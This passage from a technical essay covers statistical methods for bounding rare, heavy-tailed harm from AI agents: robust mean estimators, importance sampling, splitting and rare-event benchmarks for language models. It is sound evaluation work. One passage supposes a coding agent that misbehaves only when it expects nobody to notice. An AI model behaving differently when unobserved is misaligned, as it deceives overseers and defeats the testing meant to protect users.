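Harm is never negative, so a failure that the test missed can only raise the true average. We can therefore put a lower bound on expected harm without assuming a maximum possible harm. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that one natural method for this is valid for any number of runs, as Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003.

The method resembles the earlier betting game with the sides reversed. To test the claim that expected harm is at most m, the company starts with a balance of 1 and multiplies it after each run by 1 − t + tH/m, where H is the harm in that run and t is the share of the balance at risk. Large harms make the balance grow, and since H is never negative, the balance can't go below zero. Zhu and Duchi show that even if the company picks the best single value of t after seeing all the results, rejecting the claim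 when the balance reaches 20 carries at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim.

If 30 of the 3,000 runs had cost $10,000 each and the rest nothing, the average would be $100 per episode, and the test would give a lower bound of about $62. So simulated runs alone can prove that an agent is too harmful to release, but they can't prove that its average harm is acceptable. Zhu and Duchi suggest certifying that mean spending stays within a budget, but this requires an upper bound, which their test can't provide when spending has no known maximum.

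### When the mean exists but the test misses it

Heavy tails cause trouble even when the true distribution is well behaved enough to have a mean. Suppose harm in dollars follows

**P(H > x) = x^(−1.1) for x ≥ 1**

This is a Pareto distribution with a tail index α of 1.1. Half of all episodes cost less than $1.90 and 99% cost less than $66. Adding up P(H > x) over every dollar, as in the previous section, gives an expected harm of $11.

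A loss above about $4,300 happens on average once in 10,000 runs. Losses above that size account for 43% of the expected harm, or $4.76 of the $11. The average harm in a test of 10,000 runs therefore depends heavily on whether the test happens to include one.

The missing share shrinks very slowly as the test grows. Losses too rare to expect once in n runs contribute a fraction n^(−(α−1)/α) of the mean. In this example the fraction is n^(−1/11), so halving it takes 2,048 times as many runs. The table shows how sensitive the problem is to the tail index. Each distribution has a minimum loss of $1, and "too rare" means expected less than once in the test.

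| Tail index | Expected harm | Share from losses too rare for 10,000 runs | Chance that a large test's average is too low | Runs needed to cut that share to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 | 5% | 67% | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | $6 | 22% | 83% | 1 million |
| 1.1 | $11 | 43% | 91% | 100 billion |
| 1.05 | $21 | 64% | 95% | 10²¹ |

The sample average is correct on average over many tests, but most tests give a figure that is too low. For a tail index α between 1 and 2, the chance of an underestimate approaches 1/α as the test grows. With an index of 1.1, about ten tests in eleven come out below the true mean of $11, and the median result is about $7. The remaining tests are high enough to offset this. About one test in 32 includes a loss above $100,000, which alone adds at least $10 to that test's average.

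The sample variance is misleadingly small because the same losses are missing from it. Any sample has a finite variance, even though the true variance of this distribution is infinite. In a typical test of 10,000 runs, the average is $7 and the standard error is about $0.81, which gives a conventional 95% upper limit of about $8.30. With a standard error this small, a tester would have little reason to suspect that the true average is $11.

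This problem does not appear in standard theory, which keeps the distribution fixed and lets the number of observations go to infinity. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) points out that the weaknesses of the sample average disappear in that limit. They disappear in the Pareto example too, but that takes 100 billion runs, far more than a company that can afford 3,000 could do.

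Expected harm is even harder to measure when an agent is usually harmless. If only one episode in 1,000 causes harm, and the size of that harm follows the same distribution, 3,000 runs will contain about three harmful episodes. But 90% of the expected harm comes from losses too rare to expect in three harmful episodes.

### Replacing the average

Since one extreme value can ruin a plain average, statisticians have developed estimators that are less sensitive to it. *Median-of-means* is the simplest. For the coding agent, with 95% confidence, it works like this:

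1. Choose the number of blocks, 8 × ln(1/δ) rounded up, which is 24.
2. Divide the 3,000 runs at random into 24 blocks of 125.
3. Average the harm within each block.
4. Report the median of the 24 averages.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof that this works whenever the variance is finite. Each block's average has at least a 75% chance of being within two of its own standard deviations of the true mean. The median can be further off only if at least half the blocks are, and the chance of that is at most e^(−k/8) for k blocks, or 5% here. The error is therefore at most

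**σ × √(32 ln(1/δ)/n)**

where σ is the standard deviation of harm per episode. For 3,000 runs, this is about 0.18σ.

The procedure can estimate zero harm for an agent that occasionally causes large losses. Suppose 11 of the 3,000 runs each cost $1 million. Even if they fall in 11 different blocks, the other 13 blocks average zero, so the median of the block averages is zero. The plain average would be about $3,700. The guarantee still holds, because such an agent has a σ of around $60,000, which makes the error allowance nearly $11,000. But reporting the estimate without the allowance would make a dangerous agent look harmless.

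Catoni's estimator keeps every run and reduces the influence of large values. The plain average is the value y for which the differences H − y add up to zero. Catoni multiplies each difference by a small constant a and passes the result through a function ψ that grows slowly:

**ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and −ln(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0**

The estimate is the value of y for which the transformed differences add up to zero. It can be found by trying a value, then raising it if the sum is positive or lowering it if negative. Ordinary losses count nearly in full because ψ(x) is almost equal to x when x is small, but very large losses count for much less because ψ(x) grows only logarithmically when x is large.

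The constant a depends on the number of runs, the confidence level and an upper limit on the variance. Suppose the company assumes that the standard deviation σ is at most $31,600, which is right for an agent that loses $1 million once in 1,000 episodes. One $1 million loss in 3,000 otherwise harmless runs then gives an estimate of about $290, compared with a plain average of $333. One $100 million loss gives an estimate of about $2,200, compared with a plain average of $33,300.

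With 95% confidence, the true mean is above Catoni's estimate by at most about σ × √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), or 0.045σ for 3,000 runs. This is a quarter of the allowance for median-of-means, and Lugosi and Mendelson note that the constant √2 is the best possible. The company has to choose δ before calculating either estimate. Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce a proof that, without further information about the distribution, no single estimate can be this accurate at widely different confidence levels.

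### What robust estimators leave unsolved

Median-of-means calculates its estimate without using σ. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (van Parys and Zwart, 2026) describes a more recent estimator by Lee and Valiant that also doesn't need σ and nearly matches Catoni's accuracy. But σ still appears in the error allowance, so the company can calculate the estimate but not an upper limit, and these results don't get around Bahadur and Savage. Catoni states that when the variance is finite but unknown, no confidence interval can be computed from the data.

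The choice of estimator matters little for the coding agent's clean record. After 3,000 harmless runs, all of these estimators give zero. If σ is at most $31,600, the upper limit is about $1,400 with Catoni's method and $5,700 with median-of-means, and both figures come entirely from the error allowance. No method could give a limit below about $1,000 under this assumption, because the assumption still allows an agent that loses $1 million once in 1,000 episodes. The same agent set the same minimum for harm with a known maximum.

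Catoni shows that a limit on kurtosis can replace the limit on the variance. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, so it doesn't depend on the unit of currency. But assuming such a limit can rule out the rare failures the company is worried about. If an episode costs either nothing or a fixed sum, the kurtosis is close to 1/p, where p is the chance of the loss. Assuming a kurtosis of at most 1,000 therefore rules out a loss that happens less than about once in 1,000 episodes.

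Like clipping, robust estimators mostly correct averages that one extreme value has pulled too high. This can help an evaluator compare several agents when the data contain many large losses. But the loss that matters most in a safety test usually doesn't occur during the test.

### How fast any method can improve

If the variance may be infinite, the company must use the weaker moment bound, E[H^(1+ε)] ≤ M. The error of the clipped average then shrinks in proportion to n^(−ε/(1+ε)), as the previous section showed. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) prove in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* that no estimator, with or without clipping, can improve on this rate under this bound.

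The proof uses two distributions that both give zero with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one gives a large positive value and the other an equally large negative value. If p is small enough, all n observations are often zero under both distributions. The two samples are then identical, so any estimate must be far from at least one of the two means.

Harm can't be negative, but a similar comparison works with a harmless agent and one that loses a fixed sum L with probability p. For the second agent to have at least a 5% chance of a clean record in 3,000 runs, p can be at most about 0.001. With the earlier values of ε = 0.5 and M = 500,000, the moment bound then limits L to about $630,000, so the agent's expected harm can reach about $630. After a clean record, no valid method can report an upper limit on expected harm below that amount.

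That figure equals R, the quantity from which the previous section built its $1,730 limit. Clipping with Bernstein's inequality was therefore within a factor of three of the best possible result. For a clean record, a shorter calculation reaches the minimum exactly. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives

**expected harm ≤ M^(1/(1+ε)) × P(H > 0)^(ε/(1+ε))**

The rule of three limits P(H > 0) to 0.1%, which makes the right-hand side about $630. The company doesn't have to choose a cap, but any loss counts as harm, however small. If 300 of the 3,000 runs had each lost $200, this limit would be about $3,000, while the clipped limit would rise by only $20, to about $1,750.

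Median-of-means achieves the same rate with a larger constant. Lugosi and Mendelson's version of the guarantee gives an allowance of about $11,500 if their moment bound, which measures distance from the mean, is also 500,000. The original moment assumption implies a smaller figure, $6,300, without any testing. Bubeck and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in median-of-means for rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward can change which option looks best when rewards are clipped around zero. The advantage is smaller for harm, where zero has a natural meaning.

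van Parys and Zwart settle the best possible constants for estimating a mean at very high confidence, and find that the worst cases are distributions with at most three different values. Their paper also covers assumptions that only barely guarantee a finite mean. The error then shrinks like a power of 1/ln n, or even more slowly. If it shrank in proportion to 1/ln n, halving the error of a 3,000-run test would take 9 million runs.

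### Evidence from real losses

There is no long public record of losses caused by AI agents, so the nearest evidence comes from other failures of software and organisations. Banks have recorded losses from fraud, system failures and human error for decades. In *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004), Marco Moscadelli fitted tails to losses the Basel Committee had collected from banks in eight business lines. In six of the eight lines, the fitted tail was so heavy that the mean would be infinite.

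But a bank's loss can't be infinite, and a fitted tail describes losses only within the range of the data. Johanna Nešlehová, Paul Embrechts and Valérie Chavez-Demoulin warned in *Infinite-Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (2006) about the pitfalls of taking such models literally. Mixing different kinds of loss in one data set can make the tail look heavier than it is for any one kind.

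Research on data breaches has produced conflicting answers about whether the average breach size is finite. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2010), Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost per incident, which would mean an infinite average. In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found that a log-normal distribution described breach sizes well. Such a distribution can produce enormous values, but its mean and variance are always finite. Both studies measured breach size in records, and the cost in dollars need not grow in proportion.

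Estimates of the tail index α are also very uncertain. Even if losses follow an exact power law above some threshold, the standard error of the usual estimate is about α/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 100 such losses and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.32. The mean loss above the threshold is about four times the threshold at the upper end of that interval and infinite at the lower end. Ruling out an infinite mean would take about 460 such losses, far more than most evaluators will have.

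Faulty automation can cause losses far larger than those from ordinary errors. The discussion under a blog post, *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, describes what happened to Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. On 1 August 2012, a deployment error connected a component that generated random test orders to the real market. The company fixed the fault in about 45 minutes, but by then it had lost too much to survive as an independent business. A coding agent with permission to deploy software could make a similar mistake. The Knight Capital case doesn't establish a tail index for AI agents, but it is a good reason not to assume light tails.

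### Assuming a ceiling or a tail

The simplest solution is a justified ceiling on losses, such as the total value of what the agent can reach. But the ceiling may fail. Suppose a spending limit is meant to cap every loss at $1 million but has a fault that lets a $10 billion loss through once in a million episodes. The agent is then no better than Agent F, and 3,000 runs would almost certainly not reveal the fault. Losses to third parties can also exceed everything the company owns.

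The blog post on long tails describes a fire insurer that earns $2.5 million a month and, about every N^1.5 months, receives claims of around N million dollars. The post concludes that the insurer's expected loss is infinite. Commenters reply that an insurer can't owe more than the total of its policy limits, so its losses are bounded. One adds that claims could still match a power law perfectly over the whole range observed. Because past claims may show no sign of a maximum loss, the evidence for one has to come from the contracts.

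The example also shows how easy it is to get the tail wrong. The average claim is infinite if N^(−1.5) is the probability density of claims of size N. But the more natural reading is that claims of N million or more arrive once every N^1.5 months, which makes the tail index 1.5 and expected claims about $3 million a month. The insurer still loses money under that reading, but only about $500,000 a month.

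Without a ceiling on harm, the company can assume a moment bound or a particular tail. Suppose it knows that one episode in 100,000 costs more than B = $1 million, and assumes a power law with index α above that point. The expected harm above B is then B × P(H > B)/(α − 1), which is $20 per episode if α is 1.5, $100 if it is 1.1 and $1,000 if it is 1.01. If α is 1 or less, the expected harm is infinite. With a small data set, a developer could defend any of these values. A moment bound is no easier to check, as the previous section showed. A later section examines methods for fitting the tail.

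### Choosing a different target

The company could instead bound the chance that a loss exceeds a chosen threshold, rather than the mean loss. That chance is a harm probability, so the binomial methods apply however heavy the tail is. After 3,000 harmless runs, the chance of a loss above $1 million is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But this bound doesn't distinguish a loss of $2 million from one of $2 billion.

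A quantile is the loss that only a stated share of episodes exceed. For the 99th percentile, that share is 1%. In 3,000 runs, about 30 should exceed the 99th percentile, and the chance that fewer than 21 do is about 3.5%. The 21st largest loss in the test is therefore an upper bound on the 99th percentile with at least 95% confidence. This bound requires no assumption about the size of the larger losses, because the calculation uses only the order of the results.

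With 3,000 runs, the highest percentile the company can bound this way is about the 99.9th, and the bound is the largest loss in the test. That percentile does not depend on the size of rarer losses. If one agent loses $1 million in one episode in 10,000 and another loses $1 billion equally often, both have a 99.9th percentile of zero. In a million deployed episodes, each would cause about 100 such losses.

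The average of the worst 1% of episodes, a form of the conditional value-at-risk mentioned earlier, includes the size of extreme losses, which seems to answer this objection but also makes it as impossible to bound from above as the mean. It is never below the average of all episodes, so any valid upper bound on it would also be a valid upper bound on the mean, which Bahadur and Savage's theorem rules out. When L is $10 billion, Agent F's worst 1% of episodes cost $1 million on average, but 3,000 runs would probably show only zeros.

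| Target after 3,000 harmless runs | 95% limit with no assumption about loss size | 95% limit with a $1 million ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any harm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 99.9th percentile of loss | $0 | $0 |
| Average loss | None | $998 |
| Average of the worst 1% | None | $99,800 |

The two targets with a finite limit in the middle column are worth reporting even when nobody can justify a ceiling on harm. An approver who reads that at most 0.1% of episodes cause harm can then check the agent's permissions, rather than its test results, to see how much harm the worst of those episodes could do.

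## Making rare failures common in the sample

A company that tests its coding agent on 3,000 ordinary runs will probably miss any failure rarer than about one in 5,000. It could instead choose runs in which failures are more likely, then correct the estimate for that choice. Importance sampling makes the correction by weighting each run. Splitting saves runs partway to a failure and restarts them many times from that point. Both methods are decades old, and researchers have recently begun applying them to language models.

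### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability that users give the agent task x. The company draws its test tasks from a different distribution, the proposal Q(x), which favours tasks where it expects trouble. It then multiplies the harm in each run by the weight

**w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)**

and averages the results:

**estimated expected harm = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × Hᵢ**

If the proposal draws a task five times as often as users request it, each run of that task gets a weight w of 1/5. The estimate is unbiased, or correct on average, because the average of w × H under the proposal is Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × H(x). Q(x) cancels, which leaves Σ P(x) × H(x), the true expected harm. This only requires the proposal to have some chance of drawing every task that users might request and that could lead to harm.

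Suppose 1% of users' tasks involve a production database, and the agent destroys the database in one in 100 of those tasks. The harm probability is one in 10,000, so 3,000 ordinary runs have a 74% chance of showing no harm. If the company instead draws half of the 3,000 runs from database tasks, each database run has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and every other run has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The company should see about 15 failures. Each counts as 0.02 of a failure, so the estimate is 0.3/3,000, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 26% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 150,000 runs for the same precision.

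### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the agent also destroys data whenever a task involves an old configuration format, as one task in 1,000 does. This raises the harm probability to 0.0011. The company believes these tasks are safe, so its proposal draws them a hundredth as often as users request them, or once in 100,000 runs. Each run with the old format therefore has a weight of 100.

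In 97% of tests, none of the 3,000 runs involves the old format. The estimate is then about 0.0001, 11 times too low, and the usual standard error gives a 95% upper limit of only about 0.00014. In most of the other tests, one run with the old format adds 100/3,000 to the estimate, making it about 30 times too high. The estimate is still unbiased, but the company runs only one test, which would probably give a figure that is too low but looks precise. Ordinary sampling would have revealed the old-format failure in 95% of tests.

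Checking the weights does not reveal this problem. Statisticians often check them with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is low when a few runs carry most of the weight. In the example it is usually about 1,530, whether or not the old format is dangerous. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use this measure to adjust their proposals in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, but they caution that observed weights cannot show that a proposal covers failures nobody has seen.

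A partial remedy is to draw a fixed share λ of the runs from users' ordinary tasks, which keeps every weight below 1/λ. If half the runs are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, and 3,000 runs have at least a 78% chance of including the old format.

### Learning where an agent fails

A good proposal requires some knowledge of where the agent fails. In what appears to be the first full treatment of this problem for agents trained by machine learning, Uesato and colleagues got that knowledge from weaker versions of the same agent. Their fully trained humanoid robot fell too rarely to provide much data on failures, but it had fallen far more often earlier in training. They trained a neural network on those earlier episodes to predict the chance of failure, f(x), from the starting condition x.

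Their proposal draws starting conditions in proportion to P(x) × √f(x). If the agent is predicted to fail 1% of the time from one starting condition and 0.01% of the time from another, the proposal favours the more dangerous one by a factor of 10. Without the square root, the factor would be 100, and the safer condition would get very few runs, each with a large weight, which would make the estimate less precise. The square root gives the lowest possible variance if the predictions are correct.

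To sample from this proposal, they drew a starting condition from the ordinary distribution and kept it with probability √f(x), repeating until they kept one. This takes little compute because running the predictor takes much less than running the agent. To search for a single failure, they drew many starting conditions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.

They tested both methods on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The search figures are medians over five agents in each setting, so the savings differ slightly from the ratios of the rows above them.

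| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving in finding a failure | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving in estimating the failure rate | 14 times | 34 times |

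The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of tests. The saving is much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because finding one takes only a single dangerous starting position, whereas estimating the rate requires sampling all the important ones in known proportions. The 198-fold and 3,100-fold savings therefore don't apply to measuring expected harm.

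Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the proposal covered all the important failures. They could check the accuracy because they had run 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones as a reference. A company with a new agent would have no such reference, and wouldn't need importance sampling if it had one.

The method also assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. This is plausible for a robot gradually learning to balance, but less so for a coding agent whose early versions are careless and whose final version misbehaves only when it expects nobody to notice. A predictor trained on the careless versions might steer the test away from the situations in which the final version misbehaves.

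Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor rates a dangerous starting condition as safe, a limited test will often underestimate the failure rate. They suggest running ordinary tests alongside and using the estimate from those if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They also tried repeating every starting position that had led to a fall during training. This was often much faster than random testing, but one of the five humanoids no longer fell from any of those positions, although it could still fall from others. A company that retests its agent only on past failures could similarly miss the failures that remain.

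### Estimates and guarantees

An unbiased estimate doesn't provide an upper confidence bound. In the database example, the estimate is one in 10,000 (0.01%), and 1,500 runs of other tasks showed no harm. Those runs are still consistent with a harm probability of up to 0.2% for other tasks, so without further assumptions the 95% bound on overall harm must be at least about 0.2%. That is 20 times the estimate and twice the bound from 3,000 harmless ordinary runs.

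No proposal distribution avoids this problem. Drawing some tasks more often than users request them means drawing others less often, and the agent might fail only on those. So if no run fails, importance sampling can't give a tighter upper limit on the failure rate than the same number of ordinary runs, unless the company knows something about where failures can occur.

Suppose the company can prove that its permission system prevents all harm outside database tasks. It can then spend all 3,000 runs on database tasks. If every run is harmless, the probability of harm within those tasks is at most 0.1%. Database tasks are 1% of the total, so the limit on expected harm falls from $998 to about $10 per episode. Nearly all the improvement depends on the proof about permissions, and an error in the proof would make the new limit wrong.

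If half the runs are ordinary, weighted harm cannot exceed $2 million, and the bounds for harm with a known maximum apply to it. After 3,000 harmless runs, the all-in betting bound is about $2,000. The company can change the other half of the proposal as it learns from earlier runs, as long as each weight matches the proposal in use at the time. The expected weighted harm stays the same from run to run, which is all that the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas requires. The bound is twice as high as it would be with only ordinary runs, but the company has a much better chance of finding failures that it can fix.

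### Why many steps are hard

Uesato and colleagues changed only the starting conditions, and the agent then acted as usual, so longer episodes did not affect the weights. A company could also change the agent itself, for example by making risky commands more likely at every tool call. The weight of a run is then a product with one factor per step:

**w = Π (from t = 1 to T) P(aₜ | hₜ)/Q(aₜ | hₜ)**

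Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, hₜ is everything that happened before that action, P describes the agent to be released, and Q describes the altered agent. The simulator's replies have the same probabilities under P and Q, so those probabilities cancel out.

The average weight is always 1, but the second moment, the average of the squared weight, can be very large. If each step has a second moment of 1.05 regardless of what happened before, the second moment for a whole run is 1.6 after 10 steps, 132 after 100 and about 17,000 after 200. Dividing the number of altered runs by the second moment gives a rough estimate of how many ordinary runs they are equivalent to, so 3,000 altered runs of 200 steps each are equivalent to less than one ordinary run.

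A modest change to the agent is enough to produce these figures. If the company raises the chance of a risky command from 1% to 6.5%, each step has a second moment of about 1.05. The original agent issues about two risky commands in 200 calls, while the altered one issues about 13. A run with 13 risky commands has a weight of about one millionth. A run with two has a weight of about 1,950, but the altered agent produces such a run only about once in 7,000 runs. If every risky command has the same small chance of causing harm, the altered agent causes harm more often, but the estimate has about 2,400 times the variance of one from the same number of ordinary runs.

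The weights would not grow this way under the ideal proposal described by Yang and colleagues, which produces only harmful runs, in the same proportions as the original agent. Every run would then have a weight equal to the harm probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing the harm probability. A practical proposal has to raise the chances of many different harmful runs by similar factors, which means coordinating changes over the whole run.

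### Clipping the weights

In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh used records of an old decision-making policy to put a lower bound on the average reward a new policy would earn. They weighted the rewards in the same way, with the old policy as the proposal. A few weighted rewards could be enormous, which made the bounds from Hoeffding's inequality useless. They therefore clipped each weighted reward at a threshold and applied an extension of Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound to the clipped values. If rewards are never negative, the result is still a valid lower bound on the true average.

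Clipping weighted harm can make an upper bound on harm too low, as clipping large losses can. In the old-format example, a run that destroys $1 million of data has a weight of 100, so its weighted harm is $100 million. Such a run occurs once in 100,000 runs and contributes $1,000 to expected harm. If the company clips weighted harm at $2 million, that contribution falls to $20, and expected weighted harm, including the database failures, drops from $1,100 to $120 per episode.

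The company can turn harm into a reward by subtracting each run's loss from $1 million. A lower bound on the average reward then gives a valid upper bound on expected harm, but usually a loose one. To show that expected harm is at most $1,000, the company must show that the average reward is within 0.1% of its maximum, but random variation in the weights is much larger than that. With half the runs from database tasks, and weights of 0.02 and 1.98, the empirical Bernstein bound gives a limit of about $54,000 per episode.

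### Splitting a run into stages

Splitting increases the number of failures without changing the agent or weighting its actions. Physicists developed it around 1950 to study the few particles that get through thick shielding. It requires a score, s, that measures how close a run has come to failure, and a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on, up to the failure itself. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* writes the probability of failure as a product of conditional probabilities:

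**P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))**

Suppose the coding agent destroys a database in four stages: it finds production credentials, connects to the database, issues a deletion command, and the deletion succeeds without a backup. Each stage has a 10% chance of following the one before, so the harm probability is again one in 10,000. With a budget of 3,000 runs, the procedure would be:

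1. Start 750 runs in the usual way and save the full state of each one when it reaches the first level. About 75 should do so.
2. Restart 750 runs from those saved states, with fresh randomness, and save the ones that reach the second level.
3. Do the same for the third and fourth levels.
4. Multiply the four observed fractions.

If every saved state at a level is equally likely to reach the next level, the standard error is about 22% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 208,000 runs for that precision. Most of the restarted runs are also shorter, since they skip the beginning.

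The sandbox must be able to save and restore everything that affects what happens next, including the agent's conversation history, files, running processes, databases and clock. If a second language model simulates users or tools, the sandbox must save its history too. A test that depends on a real outside service usually can't use splitting, because the service can't be rewound. The agent or the environment must also behave with some randomness, or every restarted copy will repeat the same run.

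The score matters just as much. The ideal score would be the probability that the current run will end in harm. But Yang and colleagues note that calculating it means solving the original problem, because at the start of a run this score is the harm probability being estimated. So the company has to choose a score based on what it knows about likely failures. A score that only records whether harm has happened does not help, because it cannot be used to identify runs that are partway to harm.

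If the score is poor, the test can miss failures. Suppose the agent has a further 0.1% chance of misreading its task and destroying data with its first command, without passing through the earlier levels. The company can keep the estimate unbiased by counting such a run as reaching every level at once. But only the first 750 runs start from the beginning, so the test has a 47% chance of missing this failure, compared with 5% for 3,000 ordinary runs.

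Splitting also doesn't easily give a finite-sample bound. The 750 runs in the second stage start from only about 75 saved states, so they aren't independent and the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply. The company could divide its budget among 20 independent repetitions of the whole procedure and treat each estimate as one observation between 0 and 1. Even if all 20 estimates were close to zero, the all-in betting bound on the harm probability would be about 14%.

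### A benchmark for rare outputs

In 2024, Wu and Hilton created the benchmark for applying these ideas to language models. The task is to estimate how often a small model picks a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output when given random inputs. The model always picks its most likely token, so all the randomness is in the input. The benchmark has eight kinds of input and models with one, two and four layers. To get reference values for the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times among them, so the reference values for the rarest outputs are uncertain by about half.

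Wu and Hilton tested two approaches. The first, importance sampling, used a search for inputs that made the target token more likely. The second fitted a simple statistical model to the network's activations (the internal numbers it computes from each input) and extrapolated to activations that would produce the token. Both were better than random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

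*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to this benchmark using a method called GA-AMLS. The score is the target token's margin over the best alternative token, and failure means a margin above zero. GA-AMLS works on activations instead of text because activations can be changed in small steps. At each level, it discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the rest and moves the copies slightly at random. The moves follow a distribution fitted to typical activations. Splitting is unbiased in its ideal form, but this version is accurate only if the fitted distribution matches the real one. Some large underestimates came from a poor match in the tails.

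The test covered 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For the rarest tokens, Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the token, and so estimated its probability as zero. The best earlier activation method tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

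Which method came out best depended on how the scoring treated underestimates. The paper proposes a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty. For a true probability q and an estimate r, the loss is

**loss = ∫ (from q to r) (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−a) dt**

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent a sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. Ignoring ε, the loss penalizes a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate equally when a is 1.5, but penalizes the underestimate 4.8 times as heavily when a is 2. GA-AMLS had the best score or roughly tied for it when a was 1.5, while the method that tended to overestimate had the best score when a was 2. Setting a to 2 is probably more appropriate for a release decision, since an underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous agent. But a tendency to overestimate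 on a benchmark isn't an upper confidence bound, because it isn't guaranteed to continue with a different model.

An unsuitable measure of error can make a failing method look good. Yang and colleagues note that relative squared error can't exceed 1 for an underestimate but has no limit for an overestimate. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, a method that always answers zero has a relative squared error of 1. An average over 1,000 ordinary samples has an expected relative squared error of about a million, because in the rare cases when it isn't zero, it is far too high. In one of their comparisons, the event with the worst estimates, most of them far too low, showed the largest apparent improvement over ordinary sampling.

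### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

Wu and Hilton's benchmark treats the input as random and the model as deterministic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes a prompt and estimates the chance that the model's randomly sampled response will be harmful. The study used 313 harmful requests and five openly available models, with another language model as the judge.

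Testing only a model's most likely response to each request can miss many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but ordinary random sampling of 10,000 responses per request produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

For the proposal, Angell and colleagues then altered each model internally to make harmful responses more common. To avoid extreme weights, they could mix the altered model's predictions with the original's, or use the altered model only for the start of a response and let the original finish. They chose among these settings using a tenth of the requests. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

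This comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary responses included no harmful one, so it didn't test the method on the rarest cases, where a proposal is most likely to miss harmful responses. For one request, the method estimated a 5 × 10⁻¹² probability of a harmful response from one model, a figure that 10,000 ordinary responses are too few to check. The estimate rose to 0.0015 when another model reworded the request without trying to make it more provocative. A low estimate for one request is therefore weak evidence about similar requests.

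Yang and colleagues checked much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could calculate accurately. A typical event was a specified token appearing in a continuation of up to 50 tokens. At every position, the model assigns a probability to that token, even if it then outputs another. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability from every ordinary run, including runs where the token never appears. This provided reference values down to about 10⁻⁹.

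Iterative Unalignment adjusts a model's weights (its trained parameters) to make a rare event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It needs only a signal related to the event, such as the probability of the target token, and no examples of the event. The tests covered 319 events and two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2.

For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ and continuations of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of tests, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training each proposal took another 38,400 samples. Counting all computation, the method used about 950 times less than ordinary sampling. With only 128 samples after training, the errors were larger, typically a factor of about 15 at the 95th percentile.

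The method saved much less computing on more complicated events. When three specified tokens had to appear in a particular order, it reduced computing by at most a factor of 35. When they could appear in any order, the largest reduction was a factor of 11, probably because the proposal had to cover every order. For the most common of these events, the method used roughly 150 times as much computing as ordinary sampling. Harm from a coding agent is likely to resemble the complicated events more than a single rare word, since the agent can do the same damage in many ways.

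In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues start from a complete response and repeatedly change parts of it, favouring changes that raise a chosen score. They then use the results to estimate probabilities under the original model. Their experiments measured the readability of stories from a model trained on simple children's fiction. Yang and colleagues tested this method on their own events, with 38% more compute than they gave Iterative Unalignment. It was accurate for moderately common events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. That comparison comes from a competing team and uses events that suit that team's own method.

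### Rare mistakes across many questions

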